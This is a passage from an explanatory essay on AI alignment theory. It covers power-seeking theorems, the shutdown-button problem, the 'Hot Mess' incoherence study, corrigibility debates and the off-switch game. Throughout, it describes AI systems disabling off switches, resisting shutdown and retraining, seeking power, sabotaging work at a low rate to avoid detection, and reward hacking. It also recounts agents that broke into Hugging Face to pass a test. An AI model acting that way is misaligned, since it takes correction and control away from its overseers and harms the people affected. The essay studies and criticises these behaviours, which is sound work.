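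After a few buckets the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full. It might still have misjudged the brim, or there might be a leak. Soares's point is that a broom with spare resources will use them to raise that probability even slightly. To put numbers on this, suppose that each extra broom it enchants halves the remaining chance of failure. With $n$ extra brooms, its expected score is

$$1 - 0.001 \times 2^{-n}.$$

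The first extra broom adds 0.0005 to the score, the second 0.00025 and the third 0.000125. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a broom that loses no points for getting help always has a reason to get more.

A *penalty on effort* can limit how many extra brooms are worth enchanting. If Mickey subtracts 0.0001 from the score for each one, the first three are still worthwhile, but the fourth would add only 0.0000625, less than the penalty, so the broom stops at three. This works only if the penalty covers everything that matters. If Mickey penalizes only the brooms that the original enchants itself, it can enchant one helper and have the helper enchant a thousand more, which loses it 0.0001 and gains it almost 0.001. The penalty is also the same whether the three brooms keep the floor dry or flood it.

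Under a *satisficing rule*, the broom accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 99% chance of success. The ordinary plan already passes at 99.9%, so the broom doesn't need to do more. But a plan that floods the castle also passes, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the ordinary one. The outcome depends on which acceptable plan the broom finds or picks, and one such plan might be to build a second machine that *does* maximise the score. The threshold also matters. If Mickey cautiously asks for 99.99%, the ordinary plan no longer qualifies and the broom needs four helpers, one more than when effort is penalised.

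With a *time limit*, the broom scores only if the cauldron is full at noon. It has no reason to survive or own anything past noon, which removes much of the motive for taking over the world. If it starts at eleven o'clock and takes ten minutes to enchant each broom, it can enchant at most six. But a machine that worked a thousand times faster could enchant six thousand, and it would have no reason to call them off at noon, since a flood at one o'clock would not affect its score.

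Mickey could combine the three rules, which might well be safe enough for a job this small. A larger job needs a bigger budget and a later deadline, so the rules offer less protection. The rules also assume that developers can write the rule a system uses to make decisions. With today's neural networks, developers can only reward behaviour that looks like following such a rule.

### The suspend button

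The broom has a reason to stop Mickey from switching it off, which is the next solution most people think of. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he will do this before the cauldron is full. With its goal unchanged, the broom's expected score is $0.9 \times 0.999 \approx 0.899$ if the switch works, and 0.999 if the broom disables it. That gain is about a hundred times as large as the most it could gain by removing the last 0.1% of doubt about whether the cauldron is full.

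Soares considers rewriting the goal so that when Mickey presses a suspend button, the broom scores 1 for being suspended instead of for filling the cauldron. If "suspended" is loosely defined, the broom could exploit this by first handing the job to a helper. Even with a perfect definition, the broom now has an incentive to influence whether Mickey presses the button. If it can be certain of being suspended but only 99.9% certain of filling the cauldron, its expected score is slightly higher if it gets Mickey to press the button.

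Mickey could adjust the scores so that the broom expects the same score whether or not he presses the button. The broom would then leave the button alone, but Soares explains that it would also act as if nobody would ever press it. It would approve a software update that deleted the button as useless code. In 2017, Soares knew of no method that let people switch a system between two goals, gave it no reason to influence the choice, and gave it a reason to keep the switch working. He concluded that designers would have to work to make such systems possible to shut down, not that it was impossible.

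### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The broom is only one example, and a critic can say that Soares chose it because it leads to the result he wanted. Turner and colleagues tried to prove something about goals in general. They studied an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each and always takes the actions that earn the most reward. Their results concern what such agents have in common when the rewards vary and the world stays the same, while the 2026 theorems on proxy rewards concern how much a designer must specify.

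Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so it goes to the state with the highest reward. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these states, a quarter give the highest reward to being switched off. In the other three-quarters, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. With $k$ states to settle in besides being switched off, avoiding shutdown is best in $k/(k+1)$ of the assignments.

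Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state $s$ as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from a range of possible ones, $V^*_R$ is the most reward an agent can earn under $R$ starting from $s$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula leaves out the reward for $s$ itself, since the agent is already there. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

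In many environments where an agent can be shut down, avoiding shutdown provably gives the best average reward for at least half of the ways of rearranging any set of rewards. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise this minimum to three-quarters for a toy environment. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

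Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that their theorems cover only perfect agents in finite worlds those agents can fully observe, and that even superhuman systems are rarely perfect. The later paper extends the approach to agents that learn and make mistakes, as long as changing a setting such as the reward function can redirect them.

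### Why the theorems do not establish a catastrophe

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three easily confused claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that many agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

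He argues that the theorems are far from proving the third claim. Turner and colleagues' results concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent can do both without harming anyone. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards with some care. Like the share of possible minds that are alien, the share of possible reward functions that favour power-seeking is not a forecast. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose well, but reply that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find.

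According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's results suggest that if one assumes little about the designers, the only means that agents tend to share are preserving their options, preserving their current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. This list is shorter than Bostrom's and does not include seizing power or resources. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow mostly analyses single decisions, while the dangerous cases involve long sequences of them. For example, a system might keep a copy of itself on a spare server, which looks harmless at that step but may be useful ten steps later for something much worse.

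They also distinguish *open-ended* goals, such as maximising pleasure, from *closed-ended* ones, such as having fun tonight. Enormous power would help a system achieve the first kind but would hardly help with the second. They expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. They also don't think a system would ignore power just because it had found a more direct way to its goal. People still go to the doctor, for example, even though drinking water may be the most important thing they do to stay alive.

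Thorstad's other objections concern remedies and morals. He suggests, for example, that designers could have a system estimate how likely people are to judge an action non-catastrophic, and ignore any action that scores too low. Proving that an agent is dangerous without this filter doesn't prove that it would be dangerous with it. But the remedy works only if training produces a system that respects the filter even when its goal gives it a reason not to. Emergent misalignment shows how poorly developers can predict what training produces.

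Thorstad's objections show that the theorems don't prove a catastrophe is coming. But they don't refute the smaller result that a system with no special attachment to its own existence will still resist being switched off if shutdown would interrupt its goal, unless something else matters more to it.

The attack on Hugging Face is also mixed evidence. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and they broke into a company largely to get information that might help. This is a clear case of seeking a convergent means to an ordinary end. But some of the agents ended their own runs to inform the others, so they were not preserving themselves. Bostrom had anticipated that software agents, which are easy to copy, might prioritize the survival of a goal over that of any one agent.

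### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

Thorstad also objects that the formal models describe a system wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to reasons against doing so. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had made a similar objection in "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality" (2021). They argue that the usual case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines could escape human control relies on *general* intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, which includes thinking about whether one's goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis relies on *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. The conclusion does not follow if the meaning changes between the premises, and they say that at least one premise is false if it stays the same.

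One reply is to use "intelligence" consistently in the instrumental sense, as skill at achieving goals, which is how Bostrom uses it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who dreads future pain on every day except Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. To defeat people, a system would need predictions, technology, persuasion and good plans. Generals have won wars without asking whether the war was just, and it is hard to see why a system would need wisdom about which goals are worth pursuing.

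Another reply is that being able to reflect on its goals would not lead a superintelligence to abandon them, because it would have to judge any new goal by the standards it already has. Similarly, a mother might be offered a pill that would give her a more peaceful life by making her stop loving her children. She can think the offer through carefully and still refuse.

These replies defend the logic of the argument, but Müller and Cannon still have a reasonable point about likelihood. People develop the ability to plan together with the ability to question their goals, and a system that learned from people's writing might acquire both. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether the questioning would affect what the system does.

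### Failures without a purpose

The argument so far has assumed that when a powerful system does harm, its actions serve some goal. Perhaps they usually won't. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being a "hot mess" whose actions do not add up to anything. To measure this, they give a model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

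$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the correct result, and variance is how much its results scatter around their own average. Suppose a cauldron should hold 100 litres. One broom always pours 110, so its squared error is 100, all of it from bias. Another pours 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Its squared error is also 100, but its average is right, so all of the error comes from variance. A third broom that alternates between 100 and 120 has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first broom, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

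The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of openly available models, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The tests used a related formula based on probabilities for multiple-choice questions, and other versions gave similar results.

The clearest finding was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Long reasoning often means the question is hard, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half was much more incoherent than the shorter half but about as accurate.

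Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

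Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They make an important exception for goals that developers reward by mistake. Their tasks had clear right answers, which left little room for a badly chosen reward. Where there is more room, they worry that errors from badly chosen rewards would dominate as other errors shrink, and they want researchers to study reward hacking more.

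### What the critics said

On the forum LessWrong, RobertM replied in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence has little to do with ordinary incoherence. It measures the mix of errors, not their number, so a system that almost never failed could count as highly incoherent, and a broken model that gave the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also read most of the experiments as showing that larger models stay equally coherent or become more so, and thought none of the experiments supports predictions about a superintelligence.

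One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments on *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case* that the word had caused confusion and that the accompanying blog post was sloppy in places. The team revised the paper and the blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. But the author defended the main result about length and argued that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments are.

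*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions even the result about length. A short chain of plausible reasoning may reach only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a longer chain can reach more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and would need different remedies.

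A purposeful system can also score as incoherent. In the discussion on LessWrong, the author said that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it consistently achieves an outcome that people do not want. But suppose a system sabotages its work in a random 5% of attempts, because more frequent sabotage would get it caught. If sabotage counts as 1 and honest work as 0, the average is 0.05, so the bias² is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.0475. By this measure, 95% of the error is incoherence, although every act of sabotage served the same plan.

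An incoherent system is also not necessarily weak. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* cites Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the theory in 2023 and co-wrote the 2026 paper. He suggests that the capability an agent brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A person with a capability of 1 who applies half of it would bring 0.5. A system with a capability of 100 that applied only a twentieth of it would bring 5, ten times as much.

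### The harms each picture predicts

The two pictures lead to different expectations about what will go wrong and what would help:

| | Purposeful failure | Incoherent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Typical harm | The system takes resources, hides its actions or disables controls because this helps its goal | The system makes a damaging mistake partway through a long job |
| If people run the task again | Much the same thing happens | Something different often happens |
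| If people block the action | The system looks for another way | The system usually does not persist |
| Where the danger is greatest | Where more power or less oversight would help the goal | Where jobs are long and people cannot undo mistakes |
| Useful precautions | Better goals, and limits on what the system can reach | Independent checks, and several attempts that people can compare |

Averaging is the simplest remedy for incoherence. Hägele and colleagues found that combining ten of a model's answers cuts the variance to about a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for running a power plant, because a meltdown can't be undone.

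The Hugging Face attack looks much more like the left-hand column. Most of the agents in contact with each other did the same thing, and many kept looking for ways around the scorer. They were also pursuing something close to what their training had rewarded, which is the exception Hägele and colleagues made. The thousandfold overdose caused by confusing units belongs in the right-hand column, and a hospital would need to guard against both kinds of failure.

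## Whether a safe superintelligence must think as humans do

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict purposeful failure, and they blame it on how strange a superintelligence's purposes will be. If they are right, such a system would be safe only if its drives were very close to human ones. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, sets out their argument roughly like this:

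1. AI systems that come from anything like current techniques end up with a complex tangle of strange drives, which happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. The world that such a system would most like is basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and shape it to suit those drives.
4. So if people build a superintelligence with such techniques, it will turn the world into one that is basically worthless to them.

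Carlsmith has doubts about the first premise, because models learn human concepts early in training, but he finds it plausible enough to ask what would follow from it.

A system could have strange drives and still leave people alone, so Yudkowsky and Soares also have to explain why it wouldn't. Part of their answer is that people are rarely the best means to anything. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an essay on the book's website, compares people with cows. Farmers keep cows for milk and meat, but companies are already trying to make beef without them, and if people were better at rearranging atoms, there would be far fewer cows. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a system with many drives probably has at least one it can never fully satisfy, because a little more matter and energy would always serve it slightly better.

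Carlsmith replies that a strange system might have one strange aim instead of many, and that a single insatiable drive need not outweigh all the others. Some strange drives would also be easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares them to hunger, which a meal satisfies even though hunger isn't an "aligned" motive. Such a drive becomes dangerous when the best way to satisfy it is to get around the developers, so the proposal is for developers to satisfy it themselves.

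### How fragile human value is

The second premise rests on the claim that human value is *fragile*, meaning that a future optimised for slightly wrong values may contain almost nothing of worth. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, adapts Yudkowsky's example of the aliens who replay one perfect experience. In this version, a superintelligence has all the right values except the wish for novelty. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect this to happen, since engineers skilled enough to come so close could almost certainly stop the system before it acted on the mistake. They expect its values to be much further from the right ones, and use the example only to show that having most of the right values may not be enough.

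Another argument is statistical, an extreme form of Goodhart's law, and Carlsmith describes it as the closest thing he has seen to a formal case. Two scoring rules that agree about ordinary options may stop agreeing in the far larger set that a powerful optimiser searches. If their scores become completely unrelated there, people should expect the option that scores highest on the wrong rule to score about as well on the right one as a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless. But the agreement might only weaken, in which case the result could be much better than random.

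How much a near miss costs also depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten of them, such as friendship, novelty and music, and that part $i$ gets a share $r_i$ of all resources. The value of the future might be a sum or a product:

$$V_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sqrt{r_i} \qquad \text{or} \qquad V_{\text{product}} = \prod_{i=1}^{10} r_i.$$

The best plan under either rule gives each part a tenth. A system that lacks one of the ten values gives that part nothing and each of the others a ninth. The sum falls from about 3.16 to 3, a loss of 5%, while the product falls to zero. So value is fragile to the extent that its parts behave like factors in a product. Consciousness seems to be one of these factors, because happiness that nobody experiences is worth nothing. Music does not seem to be one, because a future without it would be poorer but far from worthless.

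Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could care slightly about humans in many ways, few of them pleasant. They are replying to the many people who hope that it would care at least slightly, and would spare humans a billionth of the universe. As an illustration rather than a forecast, a system that wants "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wishes for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nematode worms as people and build a paradise for them. It might also edit the humans it preserves, much as conservationists with enough power might remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

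Fragility does not mean that anyone has to write down every human value with the right weight. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could in principle build a system that is motivated to do what they mean, though not with current methods or in a hurry. They think it is more important that a system lets people correct it when they find a mistake. Carlsmith agrees that correction is important but is more hopeful that a strange mind could allow it.

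### Refusing harmful actions

Carlsmith accepts that a system with slightly wrong long-term aims would ruin the future if it optimised for them extremely hard, but he argues that nobody needs to build such a system. Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if its values are so exactly right that people could let it run the future without correcting it. Carlsmith would rather have a *corrigible* AI, which follows instructions and rejects what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. He points out that the usual argument for expecting a takeover applies to a sovereign too, because power would help it do good. Sharing human aims perfectly would therefore not keep people in charge.

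A corrigible system of this kind judges the action itself as well as its outcome. Someone with a rule against lying won't tell a lie now, even if her honesty will lead her to tell five lies next week. In the same way, the system would obey an instruction to shut down, even though it could obey no instructions afterwards. A system that tried to maximise the number of instructions it followed over its lifetime would have a reason to resist.

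Carlsmith thinks an AI can reject actions that break an instruction even if it thinks quite differently from humans, and he compares this task to sorting photographs. Image classifiers do not recognise cats as people do, since small changes that would not fool a human can fool them. They still identify cats in new photographs well enough to be useful. Finding the most cat-like image possible would demand much more of a classifier, because the search would favour images where its concept of a cat differs from ours. Identifying actions that break an instruction seems to him more like sorting than searching for an extreme.

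Carlsmith also imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Two honest people also disagree about such cases, and we don't conclude that one of them is a fraud. In those cases, the system might make an odd remark rather than try to gain power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a slight error in a system's long-term aims usually leads to catastrophe. They would need to show that the same is true of a slight error in its refusals, and Carlsmith has not seen anyone make that case.

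The argument also depends heavily on the third premise, that the system could take over. The slightest wish for power is enough if seizing it has no downside for the system, but otherwise that wish must outweigh the risk of failure or the system's aversion to what it would have to do. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, whose harmful options people can still restrict. He wants to use them for research on making later systems safe.

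His optimism is based on how well chatbots followed instructions in 2025. The attack on Hugging Face, eight months after his essay, is a bad sign for this plan. The agents recognised the attack as wrong, and alien drives did not cause their refusals to fail, so it is not clear that making their motives more human would have prevented it.

### How refusals could fail

Carlsmith concedes several difficulties. The best known is the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. A system that wants some outcome badly and will not lie may find a way to take over without telling a lie. To see how the number of routes matters, suppose that a system's refusals cover each possible route to a takeover with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. With $n$ routes, the chance that at least one stays open is

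$$1 - 0.99^n,$$

which is about 10% for ten routes and more than 99% for five hundred. Removing routes can therefore help as much as improving the refusals. Real gaps would not be independent, since a broad rule such as "do nothing your operators would forbid" covers many routes at once, and a flaw in it would open many at once.

Refusals also need the right weight. If a system is only mildly averse to lying, a large enough gain will outweigh the aversion. If the ban is absolute, the system may get nothing done because it is preoccupied with the tiny chance that a statement counts as a lie. Carlsmith favours a strong but finite weight, which developers would have to get roughly right. A system that never lies might also build another that does. Or its concept of lying might no longer apply to the world as its understanding of physics or minds changes.

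Carlsmith divides the work of making a system safe into four steps. First, developers get the system to follow instructions where it has no chance to do serious harm. Second, they make sure it isn't faking. Third, they learn how its behaviour carries over to situations where it could do serious harm. Fourth, they write instructions that rule out such harm. The second and third steps are harder if the system does not think as humans do, because its faking is harder to detect and its behaviour in new situations is harder to predict. Developers also have to predict correctly the first time the system could do serious harm, because people may not survive to try again.

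Yudkowsky and Soares expect that prediction to fail because a superintelligence would have more options, and so would constantly face situations unlike those in its training. Carlsmith answers that developers could raise a system's ability only while it has no harmful options, then hold its ability fixed while they train and test it, before giving it any such options. This seems sensible if a company has time, but one afraid of losing a race might not wait.

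They also argue against corrigibility itself, in passages published on their website before Carlsmith's essay. One passage, reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because solving a hard problem means finding ways around obstacles, and a programmer's safeguard is an obstacle. The kind of thinking that makes a system useful would therefore also lead it to get around the safeguard. They also expect an AI to resist a change to its goals, for the same reason that a mother would refuse a pill that would stop her loving her children.

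*Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the same website, describes workshops where mathematicians tried and failed to find a good solution to the problem of Mickey's suspend button. Balancing the two scores works only for a moment, because after a setback the agent expects less from its original goal, which gives it a reason to press the button itself. Yudkowsky and Soares take the lack of a solution as a sign that correction does not fit naturally with planning, though they admit that few people have worked on the problem. Carlsmith thinks this research concentrated too much on agents that maximise one consistent score over time. If refusal works differently, the failure of those models is weaker evidence about it.

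Some readers of Carlsmith's essay objected that, as Bostrom had warned, a system with the wrong goal may behave well until it can escape control. Another objection is that people keep to moral rules largely because they care about how they see themselves, whereas developers mostly train AI to get results. An AI trained this way might follow a rule against lying only superficially while planning for something else.

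The AI researcher Max Harms tries to remove this conflict by making obedience to correction the system's main goal, with no other goals for it to conflict with. According to Robert Wiblin, essentially no one has tested the idea in practice. Evidence about existing models is also disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a 2024 experiment, in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, confirmed what they had long predicted. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* points to a different case, in which Palisade Research reported that a model had sabotaged its own shutdown. The researcher Neel Nanda investigated and found that the models were basically confused about what they were supposed to do.

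### Whether a human-like mind would be safe

A superintelligence that thought as humans do would not necessarily be safe, because the statistical argument for fragility applies to humans too. Carlsmith notes that it applies equally to small differences between two people, or between one person's values at twenty and at sixty. In an earlier essay, he describes how, under this reasoning, more and more agents tend to count as misaligned, including humans, in the sense that nobody should trust them to reshape the universe. Either the argument exaggerates the danger from slight differences, or an ordinary person with unlimited power would be dangerous too. However, AI systems may differ from us far more than we differ from each other.

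History gives some support to the second possibility. Stalin had a human brain and a human upbringing, and his police shot more than 600,000 people in 1937 and 1938. He was limited by his need for thousands of officials to carry out his orders and by his own mortality, but a superintelligence with his character might have neither limit. Other people have given up power, as George Washington did when he resigned his command in 1783. Those who gain absolute power have usually sought it, so their record does not show what a typical person would do with it.

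A kind superintelligence might still do harm. In a discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one commenter asks whether humans who tried to be kind to a weaker and very alien species would leave it with something it considered as bad as death, even if it could communicate with them clearly. People do not usually intend such harm, but they often feel sure they know what is good for someone else.

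*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the best reason for wanting a human-like mind. If humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, and if humans can't, nothing will help. This shows only that such a machine *could* do well. The essay adds that it would need good social motives, and that nobody knows what code would produce them. Copying human thought in general would not be enough, because con artists have human minds too.

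### Aligning humans with ants

Suppose developers solve all this, and a superintelligence does exactly what people themselves want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer argues that people may still be unable to say what it should do, because it would have options that they could not have imagined and that their concepts barely fit. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans cannot imagine, so Conitzer uses an analogy. He supposes that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of the humans who serve them.

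| What the humans do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Build bridges and kill anteaters, but study nothing | A disease destroys the colonies and the humans have no idea why |
| Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| Study freely, but help only with the old tasks | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing |
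| Give information but never intervene | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| Take only actions that an ant could recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not make a fungicide |
| Protect the ant hill exactly as it is | They take over other planets to defend it, while the ants stay on Earth |
| Work out what ants would want if they understood everything | A council sends some ants on voyages at nearly the speed of light |

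The anteater farm resembles the story of King Midas, a familiar case of reward hacking, except that Midas understood his mistake as soon as he tried to eat, while no one could explain a farm to an ant, even afterwards. The council in the last memoir is trying its best, but an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant, so there may be no fact about what such an ant would want. If the council decided to maximise ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

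This argument assumes a gap as wide as the one between humans and ants, but it doesn't require the humans to be hostile or fail to listen. Conitzer admits that many researchers may have a smaller gap in mind. People have language and can learn over generations, and a patient machine could explain a great deal to them. Unlike ants, they can also state general wishes, such as "cure diseases we haven't discovered yet". Conitzer takes this reply seriously but doubts that humans can understand everything important, citing quantum physics, which still lacks a good intuitive explanation after a century.

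Some of the memoirs also end worse for the ants than others. The humans who only give information fail to save the colonies, but the fungus would have killed those ants anyway. Only the anteater farm leaves the ants clearly worse off than they would have been without humans. So a superintelligence that sticks to actions people can recognise might be safe in Carlsmith's sense and still fail to provide most of the benefits it could. Conitzer allows that people might settle for that, as long as they admit what they are giving up.

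### A machine that is unsure of its goal

Russell proposes that a safe machine's goal should be to satisfy human preferences. The machine would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. It would not have to think like a human, but it would need an accurate idea of what humans want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed a simple version in "The Off-Switch Game" (2017).

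Suppose that a machine is considering an action that would be worth +40 to a person with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. If it acts without asking, the expected value is

$$0.6 \times 40 + 0.4 \times (-50) = 4.$$

If it drops the idea, the value is 0. If it asks a well-informed person, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the value is

$$0.6 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 0 = 24.$$

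The machine therefore does best by leaving the decision to her. It has a reason to keep its off switch working, because her choice about whether to use it gives the machine information it lacks. Unlike the broom, which gained by disabling Mickey's switch, this machine would lose 20 by doing so.

That gain of 20 assumes a person who never makes a mistake. If she decides wrongly with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, the value of asking becomes

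$$0.6(1-e) \times 40 + 0.4e \times (-50) = 24 - 44e.$$

| How often the person is wrong | Value of asking | Gain over acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24 | 20 |
| 10% | 19.6 | 15.6 |
| 25% | 13 | 9 |
| 45% | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 2 | −2 |

A machine that knows a person is wrong half the time does better to ignore her judgement. This is reasonable if she really is that unreliable, as a toddler might be about medicine. But a superintelligence might come to regard all human judgement as that unreliable, and people would have trouble telling whether it was right.

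The machine can also be wrong about what people want. Let $p$ be its estimate of the probability that the action is good. It then expects acting to be worth $90p - 50$ and asking someone who never errs to be worth $40p$, so whenever acting looks worthwhile, it expects to gain $50(1-p)$ by asking first. If its estimate is wrongly 0.99, that gain is only 0.5, and the machine will act alone if waiting for an answer reduces the value by 1. The true probability is still 0.6, so acting alone achieves 4 on average, while asking would have achieved 23 after subtracting the loss from waiting.

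Human error and machine overconfidence make each other worse. If the person is wrong 10% of the time and the machine takes this into account, the machine will overrule her whenever its estimate $p$ is above about 92%, even if asking her has no downside. Its confidence could be mistaken because its designers left the right answer out of the possibilities it considers, in which case more evidence would only make it more confident in a wrong answer.

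Carlsmith and the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both raise a deeper objection. The machine defers only while it has something to learn, so it has an incentive to finish learning, perhaps by scanning its operator's brain without permission. Once it believes it has learned everything, it has no reason to obey. It might then ignore people's urgent warnings that they made a mistake in teaching it. It might also manipulate people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy.

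The calculation also assumes that training has made the machine care about the person's gains and losses. If training has gone wrong, the machine might gain 40 from the action whether or not the action is good for her. Acting without asking would then be worth 40 to the machine, while asking would be worth only 24, because she would stop the action 40% of the time.
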